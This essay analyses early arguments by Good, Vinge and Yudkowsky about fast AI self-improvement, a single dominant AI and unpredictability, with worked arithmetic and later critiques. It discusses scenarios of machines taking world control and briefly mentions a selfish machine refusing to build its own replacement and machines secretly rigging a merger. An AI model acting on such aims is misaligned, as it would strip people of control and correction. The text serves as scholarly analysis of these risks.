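# Good, Vinge and the early Singularity Institute on fast self-improvement, a single AI and unpredictability

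## Three separate claims about advanced AI, and the people who first made them

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe share a picture of how the technology will develop. In this picture, a machine reaches roughly human ability, AI then speeds up the improvement of AI, and soon a machine far exceeds any person's ability. That machine matters more than all the others combined, and nobody can predict what it will do. The picture took shape between 1959 and 2008, mostly in writings by the statistician I. J. Good, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and in their exchanges with people who disagreed.

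This section covers three claims about advanced AI. The *speed claim* is that AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, because AI will improve AI. The *single-system claim* is that one AI, or one project, will end up with far more power than all others. The *unpredictability claim* is that people cannot foresee when smarter-than-human AI will arrive or what it will do.

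The speed claim is about how long the rise from human-level AI to something far beyond it takes, not when it starts. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define the "speed of takeoff" as the time between the first AI of near-human level and one that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. Someone can therefore hold the speed claim and expect the rise not to start for centuries. The claim also depends on what causes the rise. If a government got from human-level AI to something far beyond it in a year simply by buying enormous amounts of hardware, that would not confirm the speed claim as defined here.

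The unpredictability claim covers both when the change will happen and what the smarter mind will do, and a person might know one and not the other. A person might also know what result the smarter mind will reach without knowing the steps it will take. In a short essay on rival uses of the word "Singularity", Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates unpredictability with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, arguing that to know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. This is true, but a spectator who could not guess a single move might still have safely forecast that Deep Blue would beat a beginner.

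### Why none of the claims entails another

Suppose a university publishes a method by which AI systems improve their own design, and every large firm adopts it in the same week on similar hardware. Each firm's system then doubles in ability every week, and any trick one finds reaches the others within a day. Their growth follows the curve the researchers had already measured on smaller systems, and they carry out the tasks their owners set. In this case the claim about speed is true, but no single system dominates, and the systems improve and behave as expected.

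Suppose that human engineers improve AI gradually, without help from the AI itself. One country's system doubles in ability every two years and everyone else's every three. If they start out equal, after sixty years the leader has doubled thirty times and the others twenty, so it is about a thousand times as capable. By then it administers most of the world under public rules, which it follows. In this world the claim about a single AI is true, and the claims about fast self-improvement and unpredictability are false.

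Or suppose thousands of firms build slightly better machines every year for two centuries, and none ever gets far ahead. Only the unpredictability claim holds in this case, because nobody can say in which decade the machines will pass human ability, and people at the start could not have imagined what the machines at the end would care about.

Exactly one claim is true in each of these worlds, so none of the three entails either of the others. Two of them together do not entail the third either. If the university had kept its method secret, there might have been a fast rise and a single leader, with everyone still able to foresee it.

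Yudkowsky made a partly similar division in the 2007 essay. He separated three schools of thought: accelerating change, which holds that technological progress feeds on itself and so speeds up; the event horizon, his name for the unpredictability idea; and the intelligence explosion, in which smarter minds make still smarter ones. He called the schools "logically distinct" and complained about people who mash them together. None of the three is about how many systems there will be. In a later monograph, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky gave local versus distributed explosions a separate section, so he too treated that question as one that the explosion alone does not settle.

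He also thought that the modest versions of the three ideas support each other, while the strong versions tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady historical growth in computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions for 2099. Those predictions contradict both the claim that such a future is absolutely unpredictable and the claim that progress will suddenly run much faster. The speed and unpredictability claims are in similar tension, because "It will improve itself very quickly" is a prediction about what a smarter mind will do. Anyone who holds both has to allow that people can foresee at least that much.

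### Turing, von Neumann and Ulam

Some of these ideas appeared separately before 1959. The mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion program from Manchester. He thought it probable that thinking machines, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage they would take control. His reasons were that the machines would not die and could converse with each other to sharpen their wits. This is close to the speed claim, although Turing had in mind machines learning from one another, not designing their successors. He described multiple machines, and having more than one was part of why they would improve. He did not expect any of this soon. In another BBC broadcast that year, he said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within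 the next millennium.

In five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, John von Neumann, a mathematician and a designer of early computers, discussed a conflict between two observations. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that complexity always decreases from maker to product. Yet living things have descended from much simpler ancestors. According to the university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for a threshold of complexity beyond which machines could reproduce themselves and perhaps become more complex as they did so. Automata below the threshold could build only simpler ones, but above it the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others of higher potential than its own.

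Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, judged that von Neumann had come very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Von Neumann's idea was close in structure, since the core of the later argument is a product that surpasses its maker and then makes something better still. But he gave no rate, so automata that took a million years per generation would fit his description. He also conceded that he had no proper definition of the complexity he was talking about.

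The word "singularity" comes from a recollection published after von Neumann's death. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. The evidence is thin, because it is a single sentence written from memory that does not make clear which of the two men chose the word. The sentence is also not about AI. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted it as a paraphrase of von Neumann but added that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect.

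### Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician who worked with Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War and later taught at Virginia Tech. Between 1959 and 1965 he developed the argument that a machine good enough at designing machines would set off what he came to call an "intelligence explosion".

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught in the mathematical sciences department of San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He presented his 1993 essay at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In it he used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing models of the future fail.

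Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is mostly self-educated and came to the subject through the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who argued on an email list. His early writing was about "seed AI", an AI that starts below human level and redesigns itself repeatedly.

In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It says Yudkowsky realized between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with humane values would be a problem. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that reviewed its work, the institute then spent several years mainly explaining AI safety problems to the public and to intellectuals, and changed its name in 2013. MIRI now calls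 for a stop to AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem.

### How speed can turn a small lead into a large one

Claims that do not entail one another can still make one another likelier, and a little arithmetic shows how fast growth might produce a single leader. Suppose two projects each double in capability every *D*, and one of them is ahead by a time *L*, meaning that the follower reaches every level *L* later than the leader did. At any moment the leader has made *L*/*D* more doublings than the follower, so

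capability of leader ÷ capability of follower = 2^(*L*/*D*).

The advantage from a six-month lead depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as capable as its rival, a lead that firms in ordinary industries gain and lose all the time. If capability doubles every month, the ratio is 2^6, or 64. If it doubles every week, there are 26 doublings in six months, and the ratio is 2^26, or about 67 million.

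The formula doesn't include the date, so the ratio between the two projects stays constant while both grow at the same steady rate. The ratio increases when *D* shortens for the leader first. If doubling takes a year until a project crosses some threshold and a week afterwards, the leader is 1.41 times as capable as the follower on the day it crosses. Ten weeks later the ratio is nearly 1,300, and when the follower crosses the threshold, 26 weeks after the leader, it is 67 million.

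The ratio depends on *L*/*D*, not on speed alone. A ten-year lead with yearly doubling gives a ratio of 1,024, while a one-day lead with weekly doubling gives 1.10. This is why the firms in the university scenario above stay level despite growing very fast.

The formula rests on several assumptions, and most of the later disagreement is about whether they hold.

- **Equal growth rates.** If followers find the path easier because someone has already walked it, the gap closes. A follower that doubled every six days instead of seven would make up 26 doublings in about three years. If the leader is the faster one, the gap widens without limit.
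- **No copying.** Publication, theft, or an engineer who changes jobs can all cut *L*. If every advance leaks within a week, no project is ever more than a week ahead, whatever lead it started with.
- **No third party.** The formula compares two projects and leaves out everybody else. With yearly doubling, two followers who could simply add their capabilities together would already outweigh the leader, by 2 to 1.41. With weekly doubling, pooling would hardly help them, but a government could still shut the leader down or seize its machines.
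- **Capability converts into control.** A system that is 67 million times better at designing software does not thereby own any factories or command any soldiers. How much power a given capability buys, and how quickly, is a separate question, and the formula has no term for it.

The growth must also go on long enough. If capability hits a ceiling, the follower reaches the same ceiling six months after the leader, and the ratio falls back to 1. The leader would then have a temporary advantage, which it would have to turn into lasting control before the follower caught up.

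### Asserting, assuming and arguing for a link

Writers connect the three claims in different ways. They *assert* a link when they state it without giving a reason, *assume* a link when their conclusion depends on it but they never state it, and *argue* for a link when they give reasons for it.

A 1966 passage by Cade, which Muehlhauser quotes, combines argument, assertion and assumption. Cade expected governments to learn that they could build machines with superhuman thinking ability, and expected the process to end with a single central authority ruling the whole Earth. He argues that rivalry pushes every government to give its machine full information and control, because a nation that restricted what its machine could know would get worse decisions from it, and a nation that refused to hand over control would be dominated by one that had. He asserts, without argument, that a nation led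 by such an intelligence "would quickly rise to a position of world domination". He also assumes that the rivalry has one winner. His reasons would fit just as well with three machine-run blocs in a permanent standoff, and he does not explain why that could not happen. He expects competition between states to produce the single ruler, and nothing in the passage requires the machines to improve themselves.

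The unpredictability claim shows the same difference. Muehlhauser's timeline also quotes Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote in 1974 that a merely intelligent man was "of course unlikely" to be able to predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device. He wrote "of course" instead of giving a reason. The point about Deep Blue is an argument for much the same conclusion, so a reader can see where it is weak. It shows that we cannot predict a better player's moves, but leaves open whether we can predict the outcome of the game.

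This doesn't settle which links are true. Lukasiewicz may have been right, and many carefully argued links turn out to be wrong. But when a writer argues for a link, readers can check the reasons. They can easily miss a link that is only assumed. For example, a writer who goes straight from "AI will improve very fast" to "one AI will win" without mentioning copying has assumed that nobody copies.

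## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, 1959 to 1965

Good argued three times between 1959 and 1965 that machine self-improvement would be fast. Later writers mostly quote the last version, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The paper begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Most of it is about how networks of neurons might store memories and meanings, a theory Good hoped would help engineers build such a machine. His argument about what the machine would lead to takes up one paragraph.

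### The 1965 argument, premise by premise

Good defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He then reasoned as follows.

1. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
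4. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Few people would deny that designing machines takes intellect. Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines is harder to establish. A machine that outdoes every person at design can design a better machine than any one person could, but it might not be able to design one better than itself, because a large team may have built it.

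Good argued that machines would design better machines, but he asserted without argument that this would end in an explosion. Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements might get smaller each time, or each design might take longer than the last. Good gave no reason to rule out either possibility.

Good's condition that the machine be docile does not affect his argument about speed, because a machine that ignored its owners could improve its successors just as quickly as an obedient one.

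### How long a series of designs would take

Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each later generation takes *q* times as long as the one before. The total time for all the generations is

2 + 2*q* + 2*q*² + 2*q*³ + … = 2/(1 − *q*) years, if *q* is less than 1.

If *q* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and there is no runaway.

| *q* | Tenth generation takes | First ten generations take | All generations take |
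|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 days | just under 4 years | 4 years |
| 0.9 | 9 months | 13 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 20 years | forever |
| 1.1 | 4.7 years | 32 years | forever |

No real process could fit infinitely many generations into four years, because manufacturing and testing each machine takes time. If each generation takes at least a month, the series with *q* = 0.5 speeds up for about four years and then produces one new design every month, which would still be extremely fast.

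The size of each improvement matters too. Suppose the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third is 5 percent better than the second, and the gain keeps halving. Even if all the generations arrive within four years, no machine is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. An explosion therefore requires that the gains stay large and that the generations don't slow down.

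### The versions of 1951, 1959 and 1962

Good cited three of his own publications for earlier statements of the idea. The oldest is his 1951 review, in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, of D. R. Hartree's book on calculating machines. He guessed there that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being his superior if it could do its own programming. He described this threshold but not a series of ever better machines.

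Good first described the explosion in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a research report for IBM based on a lecture he gave in December 1958. He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was "good enough" to design an even better one. At this point, he wrote, an "explosion" would "clearly occur", and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

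In Good's 1959 version of the argument, the machine that starts the explosion only has to be good at designing machines. It could design computers brilliantly and still be unable to follow a conversation. The 1965 version requires a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, which is more than the argument needs.

The 1962 essay gives the fullest account of how engineers might get to such a machine. Good, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but that only about a million of those years were in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, he thought:

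- at many times the expense, engineers could probably reach the level of a baby;
- with "a further small percentage increase in cost", they could reach "the baby Newton and better";
- people could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

This is a reason to expect that getting from ordinary to exceptional intelligence will not be very difficult. It assumes that the time evolution took indicates how difficult engineers will find the same steps. But human intelligence may have evolved late because earlier animals had little use for it, or because big brains consume a lot of energy, and neither explanation would be much evidence of how hard it is to build.

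### Bowden's objection and the cost premise

In August 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intellect would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if anyone could build one, then "at double the cost, the machine could exhibit ultraintelligence".

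Suppose a machine with the mind of an average clerk costs $1 billion. Nobody would buy it, because hiring a clerk is far cheaper. If Good was right, $2 billion would buy a machine that outdoes every living scientist, and that might be worth the price. His premise explains why anyone would pay for the project and why they wouldn't stop at the human level.

Good gave no separate reason for the factor of two. His 1962 comparison between the baby and the baby Newton gives it some support, although a machine that far surpasses everybody is a more ambitious target than another Newton. He considered the doubling of cost only fairly probable, but thought the explosion was unquestionable.

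The premise alone doesn't establish that improvement would be fast, because people would fund the step from ordinary intellect to ultraintelligence. The feedback begins when the machine's own designs make the next machine better.

### How fast Good expected it to be

In a note to the 1962 essay, Good defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He expected that problems such as those of medicine and information retrieval "would make giant strides every month", and that human scientists might have to play a secondary role.

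In the 1959 report, Good gave a second reason to expect a sudden change, one that doesn't depend on machines designing machines. He thought a mechanical brain probably wouldn't be really useful until it was close to a critical size. People would then go from having no very good machines to having large numbers of excellent ones after "only a very short transition period". This argument is mainly about usefulness, since machines could grow steadily more capable for years while remaining too limited to be worth using.

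Good wanted to slow this transition down. He wrote that work on simulating intelligence with ordinary general-purpose computers was especially important because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. So he thought the speed of the transition depended partly on which research people did first.

An editor of the 1962 volume added a caution at the end of the essay that some problems, such as psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make progress on them. The example is dated, but the general point holds. A machine could transform medicine within a few years and still be stuck on other problems.

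### Good's own doubts

Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, people would have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, translating languages and writing uninspired music and poetry. The main hope for an explosive development of science would be specially bred men and women, who might discover how to break through the ceiling. But he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed.

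Good's second doubt was that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might run into insurmountable problems of organization and become "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can be too large. This could explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are, though he preferred other explanations, such as that a person with a much bigger head would be top-heavy. He also reported R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments on small artificial neural networks might be a poor guide to large ones.

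The problem of size matters for the cost premise Good published three years later. If large brains are hard to organize, spending twice as much on components might produce a machine that is only slightly better, or even worse. Good didn't return to this problem when he proposed the factor of two.

Finally, the machine might be selfish and refuse to design its own replacement. Good answered that people could let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. The 1965 paper gives the same reply to a science fiction story about a machine that was afraid of losing its job. Good wrote that the machine "could gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". This reply assumes that a selfish machine wouldn't mind being changed beyond recognition, but it might object to that as much as to being replaced.

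Good's explosion can therefore happen by building new machines or by changing an existing one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets it similarly broadly, as a feedback process in technological development that need not involve a single program rewriting its own code. On that interpretation, the process could also include human researchers and many separate AI systems. Good had views in 1962 on how many machines there should be, but his argument for the explosion doesn't depend on them.

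### The value of the machine and the limits of prediction

Good tried to estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested that the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would put up more than a millikeynes, or £100 million, to build it.

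If the value is certain to be positive, even a one-in-a-billion chance of gaining a megakeynes justifies spending a millikeynes. But Good's remark about the sign undermines this calculation. If a successful machine is as likely to destroy a megakeynes of value as to create one, the expected gain is zero, so even a cheap project isn't worth funding.

In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until roughly 1972 to 1989, assuming it would happen within a century. In 1962 he guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did, but this doesn't affect his argument for an explosion, which only concerns what happens once the machine exists.

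So Good did not hold that the timing of an intelligence explosion was unpredictable. He did say that the explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way". He also asked, since ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This second remark, like Yudkowsky's later point about Deep Blue, is compatible with predicting what the machines will achieve.

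Good made many such predictions. In 1962 he expected overpopulation because machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment because robots would be efficient. He also expected the same machines to give useful political advice. He is therefore unlikely to have found the transformed society literally unimaginable. Both papers fit better with the view that people could foresee some large effects but not the details or the later technology.

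### One machine against the people who built it

Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", that is, with one person at a time. Suppose a thousand equally skilled engineers spend five years designing the first ultraintelligent machine, and it does as much design work as ten of them. The project took 5,000 engineer-years, so if the next design is equally hard, the machine would need 500 years to do it alone. If it joined the team, they would finish about 18 days sooner than they did the first time.

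If copies of the machine could divide the work perfectly, a hundred would need five years and a thousand would need six months. At Good's 1959 price of $100 million each, a thousand machines would cost $100 billion, so an explosion would have to wait until the machines became cheaper or someone was willing to pay.

The calculation assumes that the work of many designers can be added together, which isn't true of all intellectual work. A hundred average mathematicians may never find a proof that one exceptional mathematician finds in a week. If designing intelligent machines is like this, a single machine might outdo its makers at once. Good also expected machines to have an advantage over human committees, whose members must communicate "via the slow medium of speech". His definition doesn't settle whether one machine could outdo a team, because it compares the machine only with individuals.

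Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing from Yudkowsky's institute, used a different comparison when they defined an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads from human-level AI to systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". Such systems would clearly outdo the team that built them. But the definition describes the end of the process without showing that human-level AI would get that far.

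The computer scientist Hall (2007) centered his criticism in *Self-improving AI* on the difference between an individual and a community. He was answering Vinge and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had also warned about rapid self-improvement, but his reasoning applies to Good as well. Hall asked whether there is a level of ability at which a learning system can improve itself without limit. Chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, and early learning programs such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko improved for a while and then stalled.

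Hall thought that unlimited learning was nevertheless possible, and his best example was the scientific community. Individual scientists have poor memories, grow old and get stuck in their opinions, but scientific progress continues because somebody else eventually tries a different approach. He concluded that human-level AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists, and form a community, "before there is scope for unlimited feedback in self-improvement". Any takeoff would therefore be slower than people had imagined.

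The requirement of scientist-level ability doesn't weaken Good's 1965 argument, since his machine far surpasses every scientist by definition. The requirement of a community is a more serious problem for it. A thousand copies of one machine would do a lot of work, but they might all be stuck on the same mistaken idea, which Hall thought a community prevents. Their owners would have to make the copies differ, perhaps by training them differently.

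Some of Hall's reasons for expecting delay are stronger than others. He estimated in 2007 that human-level AI would occupy one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers, and he expected the early systems to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". His forecast about programmers now looks wrong, because coding agents have become one of the main uses of AI. He also calculated that ten years of hardware progress would make a human-level AI a thousand times as fast, and able to produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. That speed alone could let it replace a large team, but wouldn't get it past a limit on what it can learn.

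### Chalmers's defence and Thorstad's criticism

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing step from better machines to an intelligence explosion. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers, and this makes it 10 percent better at designing intelligent machines, it can build a successor that exceeds it by another 10 percent, and so on. The argument depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

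The thesis rules out the series above in which the gains keep halving. With steady gains of 10 percent, 73 generations produce a machine a thousand times better than the first designers. But at two years per generation this takes 146 years, so a defender of the speed claim also needs a reason to expect short generations. The thesis may also be false. A machine that is 10 percent more intelligent might face a design problem 30 percent harder, because its predecessors have already found the easy improvements.

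The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, built his criticism on this worry. He counted Chalmers's defence among the leading ones but argued that it doesn't adequately support the growth it predicts. The hypothesis he criticises is that the intelligence of self-improving systems will grow at an accelerating rate for a long period, until they exceed people by several orders of magnitude. He wrote that this is an extraordinary claim, so its defenders need extraordinary evidence.

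Thorstad is doubtful partly because growth that looks explosive often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from that period implied an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

Another reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and chip makers kept Moore's law going by spending vastly more on it. According to a summary of his paper, Thorstad also argues that better hardware has brought diminishing returns in intelligence over the last fifty years.

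The chip example shows why falling research productivity doesn't refute Good's argument, though it is a reason for doubt. Over those 43 years, doubling every two years made chips roughly three million times better, and research effort had to grow only eighteenfold to keep up that pace. People supplied the extra effort, but in Good's scenario the machines would supply it. If machines that had become three million times better by some measure did more than eighteen times as much useful research, progress would speed up even though ideas were getting harder to find.

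Good's 1962 standard for an explosion is also lower than the one Thorstad attacks. If medicine made strides every month for a few years and then plateaued, that would be explosive in Good's sense. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, also distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. A critic who shows that growth must eventually level off still has to show that this happens early enough to be harmless.

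### Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

Since Good wrote, the question has become partly empirical. Yudkowsky's monograph *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* opened with Good's paragraph and treated the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem, and economists now try to measure these returns. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quoted Good's "unquestionably" and replied that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if something else holds up the process.

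Their model uses *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability, and they ask how its current level affects the rate at which it improves. There are two effects:

total elasticity = (effect of existing efficiency on further discoveries) + (effect of AI capability on discoveries) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability).

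If the total is above 1, growth speeds up even without additional human researchers or computing power, which the authors call a *self-sustaining acceleration*. If the total is below 1, growth slows down.

Suppose the three effects are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the process slows down. If AI becomes more useful for research and the second effect rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12 and the process accelerates. In the generation-time example, if a generation is one doubling of efficiency and the total elasticity is a constant *E*, each doubling takes *q* = 2^(1 − *E*) times as long as the last. An elasticity of 0.8 gives *q* = 1.15, and 1.12 gives *q* = 0.92. If the first doubling takes two years, efficiency in the second case grows without limit within about 25 years. For Good's explosion to take four years, *E* would have to be 2.

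Cunningham and colleagues report that the effect of existing technology on further discoveries is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Earlier studies of software and AI algorithms also found too little feedback to produce an acceleration without further loops. The extra loop through AI capability might supply the missing feedback, and its strength is the hardest part to estimate.

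They made a rough calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures the general capability of AI models. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, that compounds to a factor of 2.4, compared with the required factor of 4. They concluded that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough, but that it has been increasing and could cross the threshold soon.

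In a July note published by METR (2026), an organization that assesses risks from frontier AI, two of the authors called the calibration behind these numbers "very loose" and described it as a first draft. They also wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

Reported productivity may also be a poor guide to how much AI contributes to discoveries. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compared an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. They started from a common complaint that agents can contribute to frontier research on their own but pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, an agent could save engineers a lot of time on easy improvements but do little to bring the difficult ones closer.

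Even a machine that met Good's definition could run short of other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list human labor, data and several uses of computing power as possible bottlenecks. An ultraintelligent machine would make human researchers unnecessary, because it would exceed them at every intellectual task. It would still have to wait for experiments to run and for factories to make chips, which Good's definition doesn't cover.

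AI companies could narrow the uncertainty. The authors ask them to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency grows in their laboratories, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. More recently, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) distinguished AI that assists research, which developers have demonstrated, from reliable, sustained improvement with little human direction. It treated the second as uncertain because AI systems are still limited on long and complex tasks.

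## Good's 1962 case for a single world machine

Good's argument for an explosion works for any number of machines, but his 1962 essay also gives reasons, independent of the explosion, for ending up with one. The passage is short and partly playful. It appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly-baked ideas" that Good edited, and it closes with the slogan "Oracles of the world unite!" In it he made a prediction, a recommendation and a point about definition, and each needs a different kind of support.

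### Machines that link up to save effort

Good thought it would be economical for machines to communicate closely enough to act as a single machine. He presumed they would form a hierarchy. He didn't try to work out how they would communicate, because the machines would suggest a method themselves.

Suppose five countries each own a machine and use it to look for a cure for the same disease. If the problem takes one machine a year, the five spend five machine-years reaching the same answer. Linked machines could spend one machine-year on it and have four left for other problems. The saving doesn't depend on how fast the machines are improving, or require one to be more capable than the others.

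Good imagined a similar arrangement for robots. People would give the robots orders, but the main machines, in constant contact with the robots' bodies, would probably do the thinking. A city could then have a hundred thousand robots and only one machine thinking for them.

Good wrote that if the communication between machines were tight enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine ...". This is plausible for hardware, since a bank's customers don't care whether one computer or forty keep their accounts. It is less plausible for machines with different aims. Two chess programs could share every calculation they make while one still tried to win with White and the other with Black. So Good's point settles how many machines there are only if the linked machines also agree on what to do. This agreement is what matters for a singleton, Bostrom's later term for a world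 order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

### One oracle under the United Nations

Good also recommended that the world eventually have "only one of these futuristic oracles" and that the United Nations control it, because several machines might come into conflict. His recommendation could have been right even if nobody ever followed it.

The danger of conflict is a reason to prefer one machine to several hostile ones. But several machines might also keep one another in check, which Good didn't discuss. Suppose each machine has a 10 percent chance of having bad aims, independently of the others. With a single world machine, the chance of disaster is 10 percent. With three machines, it depends on what the good ones can do:

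- If one bad machine is enough to cause a disaster, the chance rises to 27 percent.
- If the good machines can always restrain a bad one, all three have to be bad, and the chance falls to 0.1 percent.

If engineers build all three to the same design, the machines will probably be all good or all bad, and both figures move towards 10 percent. Good's recommendation is therefore strongest if a bad machine can do great damage before the others stop it.

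### The American and Russian machines

Good then considered what would happen if the first two machines were American and Russian. He wrote that they "do not need to come into conflict". They could meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this a possible route to world government.

The single-system claim could be true even if neither machine ever had a lead. The two could start work on the same day, improve at the same rate, and then merge into one system with all the power they had separately. A large lead might even make a merger less likely. If capability doubles every month, a six-month lead makes one machine 64 times as capable as its rival, and it would have less need to negotiate.

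Good's reason for expecting a merger is weak because it leaves out the machines' goals. Suppose two countries' machines can each achieve 40 units of what their own country values, or 100 in total if they merge. An even split gives each country 50, so both gain by merging. But if one machine can secretly write the merged program in its own favor and take 70, the other country gets 30 and would have done better alone. Each machine would need a way to check the merged program before joining, and Good didn't propose one.

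The merger also fits awkwardly with his recommendation. In his story the machines decide to connect, and he doesn't explain how the merged machine would come under the United Nations. If an American machine could join itself to the Russian one on its own, Washington would already have lost control of it in the matter the government cared about most. If both governments had to approve, the merger would depend on human diplomacy, which the machines were supposed to get around.

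### The "first" machine of 1965

Good developed the 1965 paper from talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished the published version in May 1964, according to his drafting note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. Although he was writing soon after the essay, he doesn't mention the United Nations, a merger or a war between machines in the paper's opening, its paragraph on the explosion or its forecast for the twentieth century.

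In Good's phrase "the first ultraintelligent machine", "first" refers only to the order in which people build the machines, though a reader could easily take it to mean that one machine will dominate. The first printing press changed Europe, but its owner did not end up controlling all the others. Similarly, the first ultraintelligent machine could be the last invention people need to make even if a hundred equally good machines follow within a year.

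Good expected more than one machine. In the paper's abstract, Good wrote that "later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". Elsewhere in the paper, Good wrote that such machines "will be feared and respected, and perhaps even loved", a line the documentary filmmaker James Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. This is consistent with the 1962 essay, since many machines could still link up into one. But Good's famous paragraph gives no reason to think that the first machine would stay ahead of the rest.

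### Two races to a single ruler in 1966

In two works from 1966, a race between states leads to a single ruler. One is Cade's, which argued, as described earlier, that rivalry would push governments to hand control to their machines. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Cade also said that somebody was sure to build such a machine. It would take a major national effort, but he thought the prospect of world domination would guarantee the attempt. If the Western countries held back, a country "where people are more accustomed to iron dictatorships" would do it.

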